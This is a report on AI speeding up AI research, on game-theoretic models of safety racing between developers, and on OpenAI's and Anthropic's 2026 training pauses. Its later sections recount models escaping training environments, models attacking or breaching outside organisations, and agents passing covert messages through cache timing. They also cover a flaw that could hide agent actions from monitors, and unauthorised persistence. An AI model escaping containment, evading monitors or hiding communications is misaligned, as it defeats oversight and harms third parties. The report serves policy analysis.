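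The question is harder to answer when AI speeds up AI research. For example, a leader's first step of progress might take twelve months, its second six and its third three, because each model helps build the next. One follower starts three months later and speeds up at the same rate. Another developer starts at the same time as the leader but keeps AI out of its research, so each of its steps takes twelve months. The table shows how many steps each of the three has completed.

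| Month | Leader | Starts 3 months later, uses AI in research | Starts on time, keeps AI out of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |

The late starter stays exactly three months behind the leader, but the distance between them grows from a quarter of a step to a whole one. The developer that keeps AI out of its research finishes its third step in month 36, fifteen months after the leader. Recursive self-improvement therefore makes the time lag grow for some developers, namely those that use AI less in research or have worse AI to use. It also makes any time lag correspond to a larger difference in capability.

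### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By September 2026, Amodei believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic also published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Claude may lead the easier projects, so its share of the progress may be smaller.

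The company's public risk report of August 2026 was more cautious, describing research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible.

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models without payment, though AI companies give it access to their models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised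 if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the effects of the causes simply add up, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025.

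The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7. This rose to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models, then fell to 1.4 when METR also included models from other companies. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

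A doubling of the pace would also require much faster improvement in methods. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of 15 a year, two years of progress in one year means a factor of 15², or 225. If computing power still grows fivefold, better methods have to supply a factor of 45 instead of 3. This assumes that index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which may not be true. The calculation helps explain why METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Either Anthropic's methods have improved at an extraordinary rate, or the index overstates how much more capable the models have become.

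Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

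Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argued that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. A company could therefore speed up some tasks enormously and still only double its pace.

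Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the exact causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it hard to say by how much. In a second publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low.

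### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI, by contrast, attributed its own acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although it had already seen AI contribute meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The acceleration appears in the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, which improves steeply in 2026. OpenAI published these figures in November 2026 and proposed the measure as a basis for common limits.

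If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's score of 0.91 means it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely ones (e^0.91). For a later model, which scored about 0.76, the equivalent number is 2.1. The numerical difference is small, but OpenAI reported that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results at the later model's level.

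The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the curve barely improves from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improves greatly up to GPT-6.2. Models became far more capable during the flat years, mainly through reasoning and other post-training that perplexity does not capture. The curve therefore makes the change of pace in 2026 look more abrupt than it was for overall capability. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on.

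The two companies' accounts can both be right. METR estimated AI's contribution at Anthropic as of October 2026 and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. OpenAI was explaining pretraining results from the whole of 2026, some of which came from projects that began before AI could help much. Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

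### From a faster pace to a runaway lead

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's evidence supports the weaker claim that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Whether one doubling leads to another depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new model makes researchers 30 percent faster. If the next step needs 20 percent more work than the last, it takes 92 percent as long (1.2/1.3), and progress accelerates. If it needs 40 percent more, it takes 108 percent as long, and progress slows. METR saw no bottleneck in methods, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of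 the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

A small lead is most likely to grow through unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for three such models between July and October 2026. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and competitors cannot distil it. In the equation for copying, keeping a model unreleased lowers both *c* and *k* for everyone else. But other leading companies also have internal models, and the repeated changes of lead up to June 2026 suggest that none of them had moved far ahead by then.

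How much a restriction on using AI in research slows a careful developer depends on how much better each model is than the last. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, researchers still have the previous model. Three training runs in about three months imply a new model roughly every six weeks. If the new model would make researchers 10 percent faster, each wait sets the company back 1.3 days, or 3 percent of the six weeks, which adds up to about three weeks after two years. If it would make them 50 percent faster, each wait sets the company back 4.7 days, which adds up to about 2.7 months over the same period.

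## Why would developers cut safety to go faster?

A developer that skips a safety check keeps all the time it saves, but everyone shares the added danger. This is a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Developers could therefore cut safety even if they take the danger seriously. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

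Researchers have used game theory to work out when this problem arises and what makes it worse. The probabilities in their models depend on assumed inputs, so those probabilities are weak evidence about the real risk of disaster. The models are more useful for showing which conditions make a race safer or more dangerous.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter.

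A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is large, a less capable team can rarely make up the difference by dropping precautions.

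If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both choose complete safety, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 66 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the other team's expected payoff falls to 0.34. The other team then has a reason to lower its own safety.

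The cuts stop when a further one no longer pays. Lowering safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

In this example, both teams end up at a safety level of 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. That payoff would double if both teams took full precautions, but neither team can gain by restoring its own precautions alone.

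### Why knowing more can be dangerous

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and *µ* and *e* stay the same, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2. A strong team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a weak one with 0.2 chooses 0.1 because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The weak teams' deeper cuts bring the scores closer together, so a small cut is now more likely to put a team ahead. This gives strong teams a reason to cut safety too, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

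If capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its capability advantage, *Δ*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. To catch a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. If the second team's capability were 0.85, the probability would be 95 percent.

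The table applies the formulas to other cases.

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and a larger *µ* always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the probability of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

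In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them, but the result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins the whole race. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises that work as finding that making capabilities public reduces the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Disclosure can help because developers that learn they are far apart can stop competing so hard.

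Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the added danger would outweigh the added profit even if its rival had already stopped. A firm can stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too. If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

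Faster detection does not always help, though. When firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, it can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again, but their newest capabilities stay hidden for a time. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for both to hold back. Companies that use unreleased models internally for months would make restraint harder in this way.

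### More companies, less safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a direct trade-off against speed. In practice, a company divides limited money, computing power and staff between the two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

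When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 1 to the winner, and that there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 3. Even a company sure to win if there is no catastrophe has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. But a company that stays out while the others carry on can expect −0.4 × 3 = −1.2, while one of five equal competitors can expect 0.6/5 − 1.2 = −1.08. Joining is the better choice, as long as one more competitor adds little to the danger.

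Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of companies. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies put some of them into safety. Limiting computing power in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI less safe, even though it would delay its arrival.

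Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies race. One company's delay removes only part of the danger that a delay by all would remove, yet that company bears the whole cost of waiting. It also risks losing the commercial prize to a rival. A company acting alone accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least

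*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *N* is the number of companies and *r* the monthly discount rate. The strength of the contest is *κ*, which measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the companies decided together, the threshold would be only *r*, because one of them gets the prize anyway.

In Gan's main case, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The threshold is 8.3 percent for each company alone and 0.25 percent for the group. Racing takes 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while following a common rule takes 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

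Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show that real companies race this hard. In the model, impatience and shared danger account for a threshold of only 0.75 percent, so if companies do race this hard, most of the pressure must come from the prize.

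### When the cost of safety rises with performance

Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when computing power becomes cheaper or more expensive. Each developer splits its computing power between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power used for each, *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is, and *α* and *β* set how quickly results grow with it. The variable *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. The parameter *θ* represents the safety tax. If it is positive, a more capable system needs more safety work to remain equally safe.

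Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and lower prices let a developer buy four times as much computing power, which it divides between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles. If *θ* is 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 in favor of avoiding disaster improve to 5.7 to 1, which raises the chance of avoiding it from 80 to 85 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1 and the chance to 74 percent, even though the developer uses four times as much computing power for safety.

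Developers can respond by changing the split, but for identical competitors the general result is the same. More expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if *θ* > *α*/*β*. Above that level, growth makes systems dangerous faster than the extra safety work can make them safe, so slowing growth helps. Below it, more expensive computing power mainly reduces the safety work developers can do.

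The evidence on *θ* is mixed. Most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, which suggests that *θ* is low. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI expects this problem to get worse as models improve. *θ* may therefore be low for teaching a chatbot to refuse and high for supervising autonomous research.

Making computing power cheaper for one developer has less predictable effects. A huge advantage lets that developer win easily and spend generously on safety, but a small one can make the race more dangerous because those behind may drop precautions to catch up. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer can backfire if its rival is only slightly less careful. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen therefore suggests that offering discounts only to developers that pass a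 safety audit would probably be much better.

### When regulation helps and when it only slows work

Rules have costs too, and these could outweigh the benefits if careless work is not very dangerous. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, explored this with evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy strategies that have paid off for others. A careful developer pays for safety in every round of work. A careless one saves this expense and works *s* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *p*. (Here *s* stands for speed, not safety.)

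When a big prize is close, the race has three possible outcomes. A group of careless developers finishes *s* times sooner but keeps its gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being careful if *s* × (1 − *p*) < 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But careful behaviour spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 comes from how developers share the prize. A careless developer gets all of it against a careful rival and half against another careless one, a total of 1.5. A careful developer gets half against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, a total of 0.5. The careless developer therefore gets three times as much, before accounting for speed and risk.

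If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose to be careful without any rules. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but they copy the careless ones, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, developers find the faster work worth the risk, and regulation only delays its benefits.

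This last result probably overstates the case against regulation. Han and colleagues measured welfare by the average payoff to developers, and found the same thresholds when competitors share the damage from a setback. If a disaster also hurts people who have no stake in the race, regulation can be worthwhile well below 33 percent.

The length of the race also affects whether developers cut safety. In the model's main example, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each round of ordinary business is worth 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round and far outweighs current income. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round and developers care mostly about current income. Careful developers then do well, because careless ones lose income whenever they are caught. In some cases in the model, developers are too careful and would benefit from encouragement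 to take more risk.

### Assumptions that make caution look expensive

The harshest predictions depend on one company winning everything. In today's market, a company that arrives second can still be very profitable. If second place is worth half as much as first, *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, and the two teams that knew nothing about each other's capabilities return to complete safety. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest has a similar though weaker effect. Companies cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

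Developers also have less reason to race when rivals can copy their advances, because a lead is then worth less. Gan considers an extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can get ahead, so each chooses the slow pace that suits the group. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and the more they do so, the greater the advantage of being first.

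*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that safety only lowers a team's score, but safety methods can improve performance. Raters preferred the small InstructGPT to the far larger original GPT-3, and rewarding approved reasoning steps improved OpenAI's results in mathematics. Even partly reducing the performance lost to safety would help. If a unit of safety took only half a unit off a team's score, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling *µ*. The probabilities of disaster in the first row of the table would fall to those in the second.

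Customers can punish carelessness too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) considers an unsafe developer that may be found out and lose its market because people no longer trust its products. In Han and colleagues' example, a round of business is worth 4, competitors share it in proportion to their speed, and safety costs 1. A careless developer earns 2.4 per round, while a careful competitor earns 0.6 after paying for safety. If customers leave the careless developer whenever it is found out, and the careful one then takes the whole market, the two earn the same when this happens in about 38 percent of rounds. Above that rate, the careful developer earns more.

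Jensen and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example of a product that has to be safe to sell, because buyers can notice crashes. Customers are much less likely to notice that a developer poorly secured an unreleased model. Market discipline therefore helps most with failures that affect the buyer, and least with those that harm other people or happen inside the company.

Liability can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much liability this would take. If skipping a check earns a company $50 million and raises the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, running the check makes financial sense only if the company expects that it would owe more than $50 billion if the disaster happened. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could collect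 after a large enough catastrophe. Liability should therefore deter ordinary harms better than extreme ones.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that market demand, liability and regulation can all reward responsible development, but that each may fall short when customers, courts and regulators understand the technology poorly. Companies would then have to cooperate. This is easier when they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and lose little if a rival breaks its word. It also helps if they gain little by breaking their own word and all suffer when cooperation fails. The argument is informal and doesn't specify how strong the incentives have to be.

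*Cooperating against Catastrophe* supplies part of the missing theory by modeling two firms that can respond to each other throughout the race. Fudenberg and Koh focus on two outcomes, racing and holding back. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms hold back out of self-interest, since a disaster would end their profits. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the firms' expectations of each other can decide which one occurs. Faster progress in safety research makes holding back more likely, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up has a shorter wait.

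### Predictions that company behaviour could test

Researchers can check race models' predictions about ordinary decisions against experience, though not their probabilities of disaster. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right about close races, companies will shorten their testing when a rival is about to overtake them and lengthen it when they are well ahead. Researchers could test this by comparing the time between the end of training and release with the gap between companies on a capability index. They would have to account for the possibility that more capable AI systems need longer tests anyway.

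Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that companies will put a smaller share of their resources into safety when a strong new competitor enters. In Gan's model, companies respond to safety requirements by racing faster. When the required safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of every company's computing power, companies raise the research share from 50 to 75 percent by diverting computing power from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent. Testing either prediction would require companies to publish how they divide their computing power.

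The two models lead to different predictions about how competitors respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to do the same if the company's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, the response to a slight slowdown depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the business that every surviving company keeps. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times that business and speed up if it is worth less than that. Release dates and the start dates of large training runs could show which response is more common.

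Companies' public statements are weaker evidence. The Harris School of Public Policy notes that a company may sincerely want industry-wide rules because they would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. But Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics suspect such rules would mainly protect established companies from competition. Either motive could lead a company to call for regulation, so a better test is whether it accepts rules that burden it more than its rivals.

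## Have companies that slowed down fallen behind?

Race models predict that a company that slows down alone will fall behind. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once while their rivals kept releasing models. Their experience is a first, short test of that prediction.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Both companies had already loosened rules that might have forced them to stop. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. Under the update, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that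 the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already get dangerous help from one company gains less from a second. It makes less sense for accidents, because a model that breaks out of its test environment does the same damage whether or not a competitor's model could have done it too.

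In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader's precautions also depend on how far ahead it is.

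Outside testers were also rushed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some now had days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, so they could not run large tests in that time.

Harder tests are also getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. That is a lot for a small testing company but very little for a developer that spends billions on a model.

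Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said test periods were short and access was limited because the arrangement was voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they examine. The accounts fit the prediction that close races shorten testing, but they cannot confirm it because they do not show which companies cut testing time or how close their rivals were.

The summer's worst incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, happened during testing, so more time before release would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

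### OpenAI's two training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. On 7 August it concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

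OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the slowdown that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety research had priority for the new secure environments. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

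The second pause began on 20 September. By then OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and given the models a stored copy of web pages to practise on. A model got out through an error in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot.

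OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents attack the research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that was still connected to the outside, such as logging and authentication. They also found that isolated agents could pass messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. The company fixed what it could and reserved substantial computing power for more of these attacks.

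In a 23 October post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had resumed frontier reinforcement learning and inference (running the models) on 1 October. The pause therefore lasted 11 days, and OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened. A competitor that held back for as long as it believed OpenAI was doing so could have waited three weeks after OpenAI restarted. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, hidden progress of this kind makes restraint harder.

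Outsiders also had limited ways to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

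Training still takes place without live internet access, which OpenAI says is unnecessary for training and most testing. Customers will find out whether agents that practised on stored pages are worse at handling live websites, which change, fail and require logins.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

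Persistence is valuable in an agent because customers want it to try again when its first approach fails. But a persistent agent may also look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI had a more persistent product that it could not yet sell, regardless of how the model might have scored on a mathematics test. Experiments on refusal training don't measure this kind of alignment tax.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. The requirements include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it.

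### Anthropic's two slowdowns

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises a type of task, so a developer can pause some environments and continue training in others.

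The next slowdown had no such trigger. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, or longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei believes US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably accepted this delay without the significant lead its February policy would have required for a pause. The company slowed down even after weakening a formal commitment, but that change left the decision to its leaders, who could decide differently next time.

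| Slowdown in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack, Astra's possible Critical rating | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Followed breaches during evaluations | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk environments | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks for the environments |
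| OpenAI, September | Model escaped its offline environment | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of other models | Beyond the planned October release |
| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

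Both companies say these decisions set them back. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, says the September pause came at a real competitive cost but gives no amount. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. It is credible that the companies lost something, but their statements are weak evidence of how much, because both want common rules and a large sacrifice strengthens their case.

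### How large a setback to expect

Even a complete stop of a few weeks would be hard to see in test scores. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 25 days without any progress would cost

14 × 25/365 = 0.96 points

and Anthropic's six weeks would cost 1.6. The true losses should be smaller, since each company continued part of its work.

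OpenAI's monitoring could delay the company about as much as the pauses did. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing power. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

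If all of a company's computing power went into monitored work, the earlier formula would convert a 20 percent surcharge into a lag of

ln(1.2)/ln(15) = 0.067 years, or about 25 days

at 15-fold annual growth. If half of it did, the lag would be 13 days. Pretraining needs no monitor of this kind, because a model that is only learning to predict text isn't using tools, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

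### Releases and test scores afterward

Both companies stayed near the top of the rankings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after it reported pausing its riskier environments. At the end of that month, the model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

Google then moved ahead after irregular releases for much of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives these scores on version 5 of the index:

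| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 50 |

Google, the company without a publicised training pause, took first place, and supporters of the race models could cite this in their favour. But the margins are one and two points, and Google also took precautions with its release. It worked with the US government on testing beforehand and gave the model first to people who defend computer systems.

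Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, appeared to extend the lead. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*, which reports Google's own benchmark comparisons, lists scores on the same index of 61 for Neon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. On the Vals Index, another collection of tests, Neon scored 70.9 percent, Opus 5.5 70.1 and GPT-6.2 Sol 66.1. Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two of the other tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0.

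The two reports' scores for Opus 5.5 differ by one point, half of Neon's lead over it. Google sells Neon as a mid-tier model, below Carbon, yet Neon's reported score is two points higher. Part of the difference may come from settings such as how long a model is allowed to think. Artificial Analysis scored the best public model at 65 in late November, so the model that came first in Google's comparison may not have led the market.

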